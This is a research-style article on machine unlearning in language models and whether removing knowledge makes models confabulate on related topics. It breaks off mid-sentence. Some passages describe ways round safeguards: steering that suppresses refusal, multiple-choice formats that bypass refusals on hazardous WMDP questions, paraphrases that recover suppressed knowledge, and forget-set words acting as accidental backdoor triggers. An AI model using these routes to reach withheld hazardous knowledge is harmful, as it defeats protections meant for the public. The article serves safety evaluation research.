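# Does removing a capability from a language model make it invent answers on nearby topics?

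## What counts as confabulation after a capability is removed?

Targeted removal is any intervention meant to take one body of knowledge or one ability out of a language model and leave the rest intact. A large language model learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text, and what it learns is spread over billions of numbers called weights. Nobody can point to the few weights that hold a given fact, so a developer can't remove a body of knowledge the way they would delete a row from a database.

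Removing a capability from a model may also damage its other knowledge, most likely on closely related topics. A model that has lost its knowledge of dangerous viruses may also get worse at ordinary virology. When it can no longer answer a question, it may say that it doesn't know, produce gibberish, or give a specific false answer as confidently as before. These failures cause very different harms, but common tests don't distinguish between them. Most of the direct experiments date from late 2025 and 2026 and used open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

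### Four kinds of targeted removal

Unlearning is extra training meant to make a model lose something. Suppression-based methods, such as gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO), lower the probability of the target text. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, toward a random vector when the text concerns the target. Counterfactual tuning trains the model to give false substitute facts, and refusal tuning trains it to decline or to answer "I don't know". The first motive was privacy. Article 17 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and many researchers took this to cover trained models, though that reading is still open to debate (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, 2024). Later motives were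 copyright, with the Harry Potter books as a favourite test case, and hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

Knowledge editing replaces a fact, whereas unlearning tries to remove it. Developers use editing mainly when a fact is out of date or was wrong from the start. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. A good edit has to take effect, hold when someone rephrases the question (the landmark "can be found in" Rome too), and leave unrelated facts unchanged.

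Activation steering leaves the weights as they are and alters the activations while the model runs. The developer first finds a direction that goes with some behaviour. For refusal, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, averaged the activations on prompts that a model refused and subtracted the average on prompts that it answered. With *h* for the activation, *r̂* for that direction scaled to length one and *α* for a strength that the developer picks, steering adds the direction:

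$$\tilde h = h + \alpha \hat r$$

Subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *r̂* switches the behaviour off. Steering requires no retraining, and an operator can apply it to only some requests, which makes it attractive for withholding hazardous answers from the general public.

Safety fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good conduct, including polite refusals of dangerous requests. It is the usual way to keep a chat model from explaining how to make a weapon, and it does not require a list of the facts to withhold. It overlaps with refusal tuning and differs mostly in scope, since it covers a whole class of requests rather than one topic or dataset. Neither method necessarily erases knowledge, so a model that refuses to state a fact may still contain it.

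### Two aims under one word

"Unlearning" covers two aims that call for different standards of success. One is to undo the effect of particular data. Write *D* for all the training data, *S* for the part to be undone, and *D \ S* for what remains. The ideal result is the model that the developer would have got by training on *D \ S* from the beginning. Since training involves chance, the comparison is between distributions of models. A common definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues reproduce, requires that for every set *R* of possible models

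$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in R] + \delta$$

and that the same hold with the two sides exchanged. When *ε* and *δ* are small, nobody could tell from the model which route had produced it.

The other aim is to suppress an ability, such as helping with bioweapons, no matter which documents the model learned it from. The forget set is then a sample of what should be removed, and removal succeeds only if the model loses the whole ability, including parts that no example in the set covers.

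Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Triantafillou and colleagues would use "untraining" for undoing the effect of training data and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would keep "machine unlearning" for removing the effect of a precisely specified set of data, and use names such as suppression, editing or refusal for everything else. Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the output.

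In practice, achieving one of these two aims does not guarantee the other. Bogen and colleagues point out that removing every picture of Spiderman from the training data does not guarantee that a model will never draw something like Spiderman, because models generalise. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, has the same problem. It comes with a corpus of texts to forget. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a new unlearning method, reports a check of whether that corpus contains the answers. At least one long keyword from the right answer appeared in the corpus for only 46.1% of the computer-security questions. The figure for biology was 92.9%, but many of those matches were coincidences of wording. Much of the knowledge the questions test must therefore have come from outside the corpus.

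The choice of aim also decides what counts as a side effect. Some training examples improve a model's predictions on other examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues call cross-influence. If the texts on dangerous viruses also taught the model some ordinary virology, a model that never saw them would be weaker at ordinary virology too. That weakness is the correct result under the first aim but damage under the second. The same ambiguity applies to invented answers. Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model can hallucinate about what it never learned, but they argue that this is not a failure of unlearning, which is only meant to remove the influence of the data. They are right by that definition, but the user still receives a false answer. Since retraining a large model usually costs too much, researchers most often compare the unlearned model with the original, and by that comparison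 every loss outside the target counts as damage.

### What should go and what should stay

The forget set is the data or questions that define what a model should lose. The retain set defines what it should keep. Most methods train on both at once, so that training on the retain set limits the harm done by training on the forget set. A neighbouring domain is knowledge that the developer meant to keep but that is close to the target in meaning, wording or training context. For example, vaccine design is close to pathogen enhancement, and one novelist's life is close to another's. A ripple effect is an unintended change in such related knowledge caused by the intervention.

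Developers have to decide where the target ends and neighbouring topics begin, which is often awkward. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget bomb-making ought to lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. A request to forget Stephen King might cover his biography, the novels, the quotations or the films. Two developers who set different boundaries could disagree about the same wrong answer, with one counting it as a side effect and the other as thorough removal.

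### Inventing, declining and breaking down

A confabulation is a fluent, specific and false answer, given as fact, where the model should have answered correctly or admitted ignorance. The US standards institute NIST uses the word much as we do here in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), for false content that a system presents confidently and that may mislead users. "Hallucination" is the more common term. *Confabulation* (2024), a paper on the possible value of such output, gives one reason some writers avoid it, which is that a hallucination is a false perception, so the word suggests that a language model has sensory experiences.

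Some researchers define "confabulation" more narrowly, and their definitions conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* applies the word only to wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that the model may answer differently if asked again. Its example is a model that names a cancer drug's target correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for errors that persist however the question is rephrased or the settings are changed, and would call the cancer-drug error a "semantic illusion". The broad sense suits the study of removal better, because a user who gets a false answer can't tell which kind it is. The test that Kim and colleagues propose is still useful for diagnosis. If any paraphrase restores the right answer, the intervention has blocked access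 to the knowledge rather than destroyed it.

An abstention is a reply that declines to answer or says the model does not know. Graders differ on borderline cases. Kim and colleagues count "I am not sure but maybe ..." as expressed uncertainty even when a wrong guess follows, because the reader has been warned. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of factual recall, sorts replies into four classes and illustrates them with a question about the heating value of coke made from coal. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, and "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is wrong. A reply that the model is not certain of the exact value without checking a source counts as not attempted.

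Incoherence is output so repetitive, irrelevant or unreadable that it cannot mislead as a confabulation can. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows the contrast with one question about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart. After RMU, a model made up a description of the drug, while after NPO it repeated abnormal tokens. Both models have forgotten Vioxx by the usual score, but only the RMU model's answer could harm a patient who believed it.

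### Why multiple-choice accuracy cannot tell them apart

Most tests of removal use multiple-choice questions with four options, and developers hope accuracy on the target will fall to 25%, the score expected from random guessing. That score doesn't show whether the model confabulates. A model that scores 25% might confidently assert falsehoods, might say "I don't know" if allowed to, or might be so broken that its choice of letter is noise. A fall from 80% to 50% in a neighbouring domain is ambiguous in the same way.

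The multiple-choice format also changes the behaviour being tested. Epifantsev and colleagues put the WMDP questions to two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with and without the answer options. The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Llama almost always answered even the questions it had refused in most of its ten open-ended runs, and it chose the right letter about as often on those as on questions it had never refused. Inside Llama, the activations for the questions it usually refused had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form but about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, which is close to that of harmless prompts. The researchers then disabled the ten attention heads (small components that move information between words) that contributed most to the choice of a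 letter. The probability of the right letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose modestly, from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads had no such effect. The evidence from Qwen was weaker. Neither model had gone through unlearning, but if multiple-choice questions hide an ordinary model's refusals, they are unlikely to reveal admissions of ignorance from a model that has.

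Adding a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", can also mislead. In an experiment on WMDP's biology questions in *Leak@k* (2025), the original model chose that option 12.4% of the time, an RMU model 62.5% and an NPO model 94.2%. The NPO model frequently wrote gibberish in open-ended answers, so its high score is weak evidence of honesty. The experiment ranked the options by the probability of their content, so a model trained to assign low probability to hazardous text would probably favour the one option that contains none. Gu and colleagues found that some models trained by gradient ascent often picked the "I don't know" option when its position was fixed, but their rate dropped toward chance when the researchers shuffled the options. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) now uses ten different phrasings of its "I don't know" option. Only open-ended answers, sorted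 into right, wrong, abstaining and incoherent, distinguish these outcomes directly.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a developer asks a model 100 open-ended questions from a neighbouring domain. The model gets 80 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 15. The developer then removes the capability in two different ways, producing models A and B. Neither model gives incoherent replies.

| | Before removal | Model A | Model B |
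|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| Abstained | 15 | 40 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of questions answered | 85% | 60% | 95% |
| Error among answered questions | 5.9% | 16.7% | 47.4% |
| Conditional confabulation rate | 25% | 20% | 90% |

Write *c* for right answers, *w* for wrong ones, *a* for abstentions and *g* for incoherent replies. Error among answered questions, which *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) also gives under its conventional name of selective risk, is *w* / (*c* + *w*). It is the risk to a user who has just received an answer. The conditional confabulation rate leaves out the right answers:

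$$\text{conditional confabulation rate} = \frac{w}{w + a + g}$$

It measures how often the model gives a false answer when it fails to give a right one. Jackson and colleagues call almost the same fraction the hallucination rate, but add partly correct answers to the denominator. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for healthcare assistants, has an equivalent measure. Neither counts incoherent replies separately. This hardly matters for a healthy model, but gibberish from a damaged one enlarges the denominator, so a model that has broken down can have a misleadingly low rate.

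False answers increased in both models, for different reasons. Model A gives 10, up from 5, because there are now 50 questions it cannot answer correctly instead of 20. Its rate of false answers on those questions fell from 25% to 20%, so it is slightly less likely to invent an answer than before. At the old rate, the 50 questions would have produced 12 or 13 false answers. Model B gives 45, which lost knowledge alone cannot explain, so it must also have become much more likely to invent answers. Counting false answers would not reveal this difference in cause, and measuring accuracy would not distinguish the two models at all.

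The rates before and after removal are also hard to compare, because the original model failed 20 questions and each model fails a different set of 50 after removal. A model might guess more readily on a topic it used to know than on one it never learned. The sample is also small. With 20 failures, one extra false answer changes the rate by five percentage points. Nor does a low rate show that a model is useful, since a model that declined every question would score zero.

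Ordinary models that have had no capability removed can differ as much as A and B do. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about entities in a knowledge graph, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers 38.80% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of the questions and Gemma on 58.67%. Those are about 49% and 96% of the questions that each model did not answer acceptably. This rate also varies widely among the strongest current systems. On the live leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score (right minus wrong) of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or about 57% of those it did not get right. A rate measured after removal therefore means little without the same model's rate before removal.

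### Confidence as a guide to error

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. Developers can attach a confidence to each answer using the probability that the model assigns to its own words, a percentage that it states on request, or how often it gives the same answer across repeated runs. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

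Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. The tester sorts *n* answers by confidence into *M* groups, *B*₁ to *B*ₘ, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose that model B's average confidence on the 95 questions it answered is 85%. It got 50 of them right, or 52.6%, so its confidence is about 32 points too high. Its ECE is at least that large, and larger if B is underconfident in some groups of answers rather than overconfident in all of them. The small sample also inflates the ECE, because with ten groups of nine or ten answers each, chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy.

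A developer may care less about the level of confidence than about its order. If wrong answers reliably get lower confidence than right ones, the system can answer the safe questions and pass the others to a person. The risk-coverage curve shows how well that would work. The tester ranks the answers from most to least confident and computes the error rate among the first one, the first two, and so on to the last. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of these error rates. With *e*ᵢ equal to 1 if the *i*-th most confident answer is wrong and 0 if it is right,

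$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

Suppose a model gives four answers, two of them wrong. If it is more confident in the right ones, the error rates as answers are added from most to least confident are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, and their average, the AURC, is 0.21. If it is more confident in the wrong ones, the AURC is 0.79. A higher value means that confidence is a worse guide to correctness.

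The two measures can disagree. Subtracting 32 points from every confidence that B reports would close its average gap but leave the ranking, and therefore the AURC, unchanged. AURC also has a weakness, because it rises with the number of errors as well as with bad ranking. B's AURC would be about 0.14 if it ranked its 95 answers perfectly, and about 0.47 if its confidence carried no information. For model A, with 10 errors in 60 answers, the corresponding values are 0.02 and 0.17. An AURC of 0.15 would therefore be close to the best possible for B, but only a little better than random ranking for A.

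## Why would a model that has lost knowledge invent an answer?

Language models guess by default. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to continue text with whatever is likely to come next, and almost any sentence that starts "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" goes on to name a sport. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave that opening to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku without chat formatting. It answered "pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. When asked the same thing as a chat question, it apologised and said that it could find no record of such a sportsman. It had learned to reply that way in later training, but such training does not always prevent guessing. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give a date only if it knew it, and gave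 three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper also argues that standard training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none.

A missing fact is therefore enough to produce some false answers, however the developer removed it, and even in the retrained model that Yoon and colleagues use as the standard. Invention beyond that level needs another explanation, especially on neighbouring topics, where the model should still have the facts. The training objective may not specify what the model should answer instead. The model may still recognise a name after losing the facts that went with it. Or the removed topic may share internal representations with its neighbours, so that damaging one also damages the others. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same model.

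### What the training objectives leave open

Most unlearning methods adjust a model's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The loss has one part for the forget set *F* and one for the retain set, with a factor *λ* that sets the balance:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}$$

The retain part usually penalises departures from the original model on the retain set. The forget part is where the methods differ. Write *π*_θ(*y* | *x*) for the probability that a model with weights *θ* gives answer *y* to question *x*. Gradient ascent makes the average log-probability of the target answers as low as it can:

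$$\mathcal L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\in F}\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

Nothing in this formula refers to any answer other than the target, but the probability taken from the target has to go somewhere. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If *p*ₖ is the current probability of token *k*, one training step of size *η* changes the scores by

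$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_k = +\eta\,p_k \quad (k \neq y)$$

Each alternative thus gains in proportion to the probability it already had. Suppose the right answer starts at 70%, one plausible wrong answer at 20%, and the first word of an admission of ignorance at 2%, with the other 8% spread thinly over thousands of tokens. After five steps of training that only suppresses the right answer, with *η* = 1, the right answer has fallen to about 2% and the plausible wrong answer has risen to 94%, so the model is now confidently wrong. The admission of ignorance has fallen to 1%.

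This calculation assumes that each score can change independently. In a real network, all the scores depend on the same weights, and training runs over thousands of passages. Training repeatedly pushes down tokens that occur often in the forget set, while tokens that never occur there can only gain. Log-probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. A little gradient ascent should therefore produce plausible substitutes, and a lot should produce an extreme preference for odd tokens. Gu and colleagues found evidence for the second prediction in very peaked first-token distributions, which often favoured rare or irrelevant tokens. The evidence for the first is more indirect. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a paper on models that make up names of software packages, reports, citing Tan and colleagues, that aggressive unlearning harms a model's general usefulness,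 while conservative unlearning leaves it filling the gap with new fabrications.

Negative preference optimization compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. With *r* for the target answer's current probability divided by its probability in that copy, and *β* for a constant that the developer chooses, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in F}\,\bigl[\log(1+r^{\beta})\bigr]$$

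The gradient of NPO points in the same direction as that of gradient ascent, but its strength is multiplied by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β). This multiplier is 1 at the start, when *r* = 1, and falls toward zero as the target becomes less likely. How soon it falls depends on *β* and the length of the answer. With *β* = 0.1, a one-token answer has to become about 3.5 billion times less likely before the multiplier drops below a fifth. A fifty-token answer reaches that point once each token has become about 36% less likely on average.

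Gu and colleagues argue that NPO inherits the unlimited growth of gradient ascent. This does not follow from their formula, in which the loss approaches zero and the gradient fades. NPO should therefore break down more slowly than gradient ascent. But the fading limits only how far the probability moves, not where it goes, so the plausible wrong answer still gains the most. Their NPO models nevertheless developed extreme token preferences, which suggests that in practice the gradient faded too late or did its damage through the shared weights before it faded.

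RMU's loss does not mention answers at all. It acts on the activation *h*_θ(*t*) at one chosen layer, for each token *t* of a forget-set text:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb E_{x\in F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\bigl\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\bigr\rVert^2\right]$$

Here *u* is a fixed random direction of length one, and *c* sets how far along *u* the activation should lie. The later layers can still produce fluent text, but they receive little information about the question. The model should therefore choose more or less at random on multiple-choice questions and write something generic or made up on open-ended ones. It may write nonsense instead if the displaced activation is unlike anything the later layers processed in training.

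A related method, maximum-entropy unlearning, works on the output instead. It trains the model to spread its probability as evenly as possible over all tokens:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ME}} = \mathbb E_{x\in F}\left[\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x)\log \pi_\theta(v\mid x)\right]$$

If training succeeded completely, the model would output random tokens. If it succeeded partly, the model would still favour some answer but with low confidence, which should at least be a sign that the answer may be wrong. After gradient ascent, by contrast, the model may give wrong answers with near-total confidence.

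Counterfactual tuning and refusal tuning do specify a replacement. Both use the ordinary training loss, with a new answer *y*′ in place of the old one:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{replace}} = \mathbb E_{x\in F}\,\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\bigr]$$

In counterfactual tuning, *y*′ is a false fact, so the developer is training the model to confabulate about the target. Gu and colleagues object that a made-up substitute misleads a user more than an admission of ignorance does. The formula does not show whether the model learns only those substitutes or also a wider habit of answering such questions falsely.

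In refusal tuning, *y*′ comes from a short list of phrases such as "I don't know". Training on thousands of different questions raises the probability of the same few openings, and the easiest rule for the model to learn may depend on a question's wording rather than its subject. Such a rule would refuse harmless questions that share vocabulary with the target questions, and would answer target questions phrased in unfamiliar words. Gu and colleagues report that their refusal-tuned models tended to link "I don't know" to particular phrasings and often did not refuse when the question changed form. If so, refusal tuning should produce more needless refusals than invented answers on nearby topics, at least while the model retains the facts.

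### Familiar names without the facts

A chat model has to decide whether to answer before it writes anything. Two studies of ordinary models suggest that this decision depends partly on whether the model recognises the name in the question, which is different from having the fact the user wants.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this recognition inside Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of the directions, or features, correspond to something a person can name. The researchers asked Gemma about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They then scored each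 feature *j* by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

Some features were active almost exclusively on either known or unknown entities, and the best of them worked for all four types of entity. The top unknown-entity feature fired on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan", and the known-entity feature fired on "Michael Jordan".

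These features affect whether the model refuses or answers. When the researchers steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma with the unknown-entity feature, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The larger Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

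The two features also changed how the model looked up facts. Some attention heads carry attributes from a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. The unknown-entity feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, and the known-entity feature increased it.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a related pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for known names and known answers suppress it, as happens for "Michael Jordan" but not for "Michael Batkin". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on a question about Batkin's sport, the model named a seemingly random one, in some cases chess. When they weakened the same features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified" instead of basketball.

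The same work contains a natural example of a model recognizing a name without knowing the answer. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined when asked for a paper by a less famous researcher, without any intervention.

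Recognition clearly influences refusal in these models, but other parts of the mechanism are still unknown. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The proposed circuit implies that activating the unknown-name features should make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, but activating them was not enough. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

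Suppose a developer uses unlearning to remove the link between a novelist and the city where she was born, but her name still activates the known-entity features. When a user asks where she was born, those features suppress the "can't answer" pathway, so the model starts to answer. The attention heads still retrieve the remaining information linked to her name, such as her nationality, period and genre, and the final layers produce a city that fits. The answer is wrong but of the right kind, just as Haiku named a real deep-learning paper for a deep-learning researcher. If the removal had also stopped her name from activating the known-entity features, the model should have refused by default.

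If this is right, invention could be worse in neighbouring domains than on the target. Training on the forget set acts directly on the target's names, and may stop the model recognising them as well as remove the facts. The model loses facts about neighbouring names only as a side effect, and recognising a name probably takes less information than recalling a date or a dosage. On a moderately damaged neighbouring topic, the model would then lack the answer but still recognise the name, so it would not abstain. This prediction is an inference from ordinary models.

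The closest test on unlearned models covers only half of the argument. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, applied the method of Ferrando and colleagues to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They report that suppression-based unlearning leaves the model's internal representation of a forgotten person largely intact. Their own method targets that representation. With *K* for the set of known-entity features, *U* for the unknown-entity features and *z*ⱼ for the strength of feature *j* on the last token of the name (before the autoencoder's threshold), it minimises at each selected layer

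$$\mathcal L_{\text{recognition}} = \sum_{j\in K}\max(z_j + c,\,0) + \sum_{j\in U}\max(-z_j + c,\,0)$$

The loss reaches zero once every known-entity feature is below −*c* and every unknown-entity feature is above *c*. Unlike gradient ascent, this training therefore has a definite end point, at which the model treats the name as one it has never encountered.

So there is direct evidence, for named people and models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, that familiarity can remain after facts are suppressed. The test does not show whether that familiarity causes invention, because it scores replies to questions about 200 real people only by whether they contain the correct answer. A fabricated birthplace and "I don't know" both count as successful forgetting. Yamashita and colleagues describe their model's text about Stephen King as coherent and fluent but without the correct facts, which would fit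 an invented biography at least as well as a reply admitting ignorance. A direct test would strengthen the unknown-entity features in a model after gradient ascent or NPO, count how many false answers became abstentions, and compare the result with strengthening random directions.

Some weaker evidence comes from a model that processes images as well as text. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for making such models forget private facts about people, includes transcripts for three people the model was meant to forget. The model's written reasoning starts by accurately describing the person, for example as a girl with short dark hair and a pink headband. It then gives a plausible but false private detail, and on multiple-choice questions it makes up a justification for the wrong option. This resembles the predicted pattern, but a model can describe a headband without recognising the person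 wearing it. The transcripts therefore show that the model could still perceive what was in the image, but not whether the person still seemed familiar to it.

Fame alone is a poor predictor of invention. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists in which one candidate was right and another wrong. In every model setting, hallucination was less common when the wrong candidate was the more famous. The rate fell from 34.19% to 17.40% for one Claude setting and from 41.25% to 34.69% for one DeepSeek setting. The paper attributes the errors to more specific associations, between a person and an institution, award or field. The Karpathy error fits that explanation, since the association there was with deep learning. The result is stronger evidence against a simple rule that familiar names lead to false answers than against the hypothesis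 about unlearning. An ordinary model has usually learned the most facts about the most famous people, whereas unlearning could remove the facts about a person and leave the name familiar.

### How damage reaches related concepts

Models do not store each concept separately. Related concepts produce similar activations, so a change to the weights that alters one will usually alter the others. A single layer with no other complications shows why. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights *W*. Suppose a developer wants the input for the target, *x*_f, to produce a new output *v*, and makes the smallest change Δ*W* that achieves it. The output for a neighbouring concept *x*_n then moves by

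$$\Delta W\,x_n = \frac{x_f\cdot x_n}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\,\bigl(v - W x_f\bigr)$$

If the inputs for the target and its neighbour have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, the neighbour shifts 60% as far as the target. An unrelated concept whose input is at right angles to the target's does not shift. The same arithmetic applies to a knowledge edit that gives one input a new output.

Real networks have many layers and are not linear, and the retain part of the loss counteracts the shift, but only on the texts in the retain set. For hazardous biology, the retain set is often WikiText, a collection of general Wikipedia articles, and only a tiny part of it covers ordinary virology. The concepts that shift most may therefore be the least protected.

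RMU makes the shift unusually destructive, because it sends every forget-set activation to the same place. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split its loss into two terms. For *m* activations *z*₁ to *z*ₘ with mean *z̄*, and leaving out a constant factor,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert z_j - c\,u\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar z - c\,u\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert z_j - \bar z\rVert^2$$

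The first term on the right moves the average activation to the random target. The second shrinks the differences between activations toward zero. The paper illustrates the effect with a fictitious author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If RMU succeeds completely, the later layers receive the same activation for both parents, so the model must give the same occupation for both or no answer for either. This follows from the algebra when the collapse is complete, but in practice training stops earlier, so the activations will usually keep some of their differences.

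Avoiding the collapse does not stop the model from inventing answers. Shkabrii and colleagues propose a method, PINT, that only makes the model's internal state statistically independent of the words it should forget. The activations for the two parents can then remain different, and the model can give them different occupations, such as actor and literature professor. These answers meet the method's standard because they no longer carry any information about the florist or the game developer, but they are confabulations by the definition used here. Even with perfect erasure, some other part of the training would determine whether the model gives a false answer or abstains.

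A partial shift may be worse than a complete one for a neighbouring concept, because the later layers might receive enough of the original activation to identify the topic and write about it fluently, but too little to recover the exact fact. The overlap between representations and the collapse under RMU both have good support, but the step from a partial shift to a specific false answer is conjecture. The connections between concepts do seem to affect the type of failure. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that as pieces of knowledge become more entangled, recall of the forgotten facts and hallucination move in opposite directions. However, its "hallucination" category includes incoherent text, and it counts plausible falsehoods separately, so the finding doesn't measure how often models confabulate.

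### Forget-set words in harmless questions

A harmless question can also contain words from the material the model was trained to forget. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects. They replaced a randomly chosen wrong option in its questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set for hazardous biology. This should, if anything, make the exam slightly easier for an intact model, since the name of a virus is an obviously wrong answer to most questions.

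The unlearned models did much worse. Dang and colleagues report results for Zephyr-7B after nine unlearning methods. RMU and two variants of it reduced accuracy by an average of 23.3% relative to the original model, with 19.0% for RMU itself. The other six methods, which belonged to the NPO family or used a similar loss that trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the target answer, reduced it by 43.3% on average and 58.4% at worst. Zephyr normally answers about 58% of MMLU correctly, so the worst reduction would leave it at roughly the 25% expected from guessing. Standard tests showed little sign of the problem. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the RMU model scored 38.6 and the original 38.5.

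The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears in its input. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, but here the forget training creates one by accident. It trains the model to displace its activations when certain words appear, and the model still does this when those words appear in other contexts. The "SARS-CoV-2" option therefore has this effect just by being present, even if it is irrelevant to the question.

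Two further results support this account. If the trigger works by displacing activations, a larger displacement in training should do more harm. Accuracy on the altered exam did tend to fall when the researchers raised RMU's strength *c* and kept the layer fixed. They also added small random noise to the retain-set activations during training to make the model less sensitive to such displacements. This recovered an average of 66.3% of the lost accuracy for the RMU-type methods and 51.7% for the others. It is weaker evidence for the trigger than the effect of *c*, because noise might also make a model more robust for other reasons.

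We are less certain how a triggered model would answer in its own words, because a multiple-choice exam can't distinguish invented answers from nonsense. Dang and colleagues expect some answers to be coherent but wrong and others to be nonsense, because in their theory the trigger word shifts the output in a random direction. A random shift seems unlikely to produce an admission of ignorance. The prediction is different after refusal tuning, because the developer has trained the model to respond to the same words with "I don't know". A stray mention of a virus might then be enough to cause a refusal.

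## How far from the target does unlearning damage knowledge?

If related concepts share representations, unlearning should do the most damage to the topics closest to the target. A broad exam such as MMLU can't test this, because its questions were not selected by how close they are to the material a model should forget. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) generated questions at many distances from one target, hazardous biology, and plotted accuracy loss against distance.

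### Questions sorted by distance

The benchmark starts from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. A language model gives each question a topic, so that one about how anthrax toxin forms gets the topic *Bacillus anthracis*. There are 584 of these seed topics. For each seed, a search system lists the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles, and an article's rank in the list is its distance from the seed. The researchers took every fifth rank, had one language model extract facts from each article, and had another turn the facts into five multiple-choice questions. The result covers 70,706 articles and 352,961 questions. For the seed "Influenza B virus", the list runs roughly like this:

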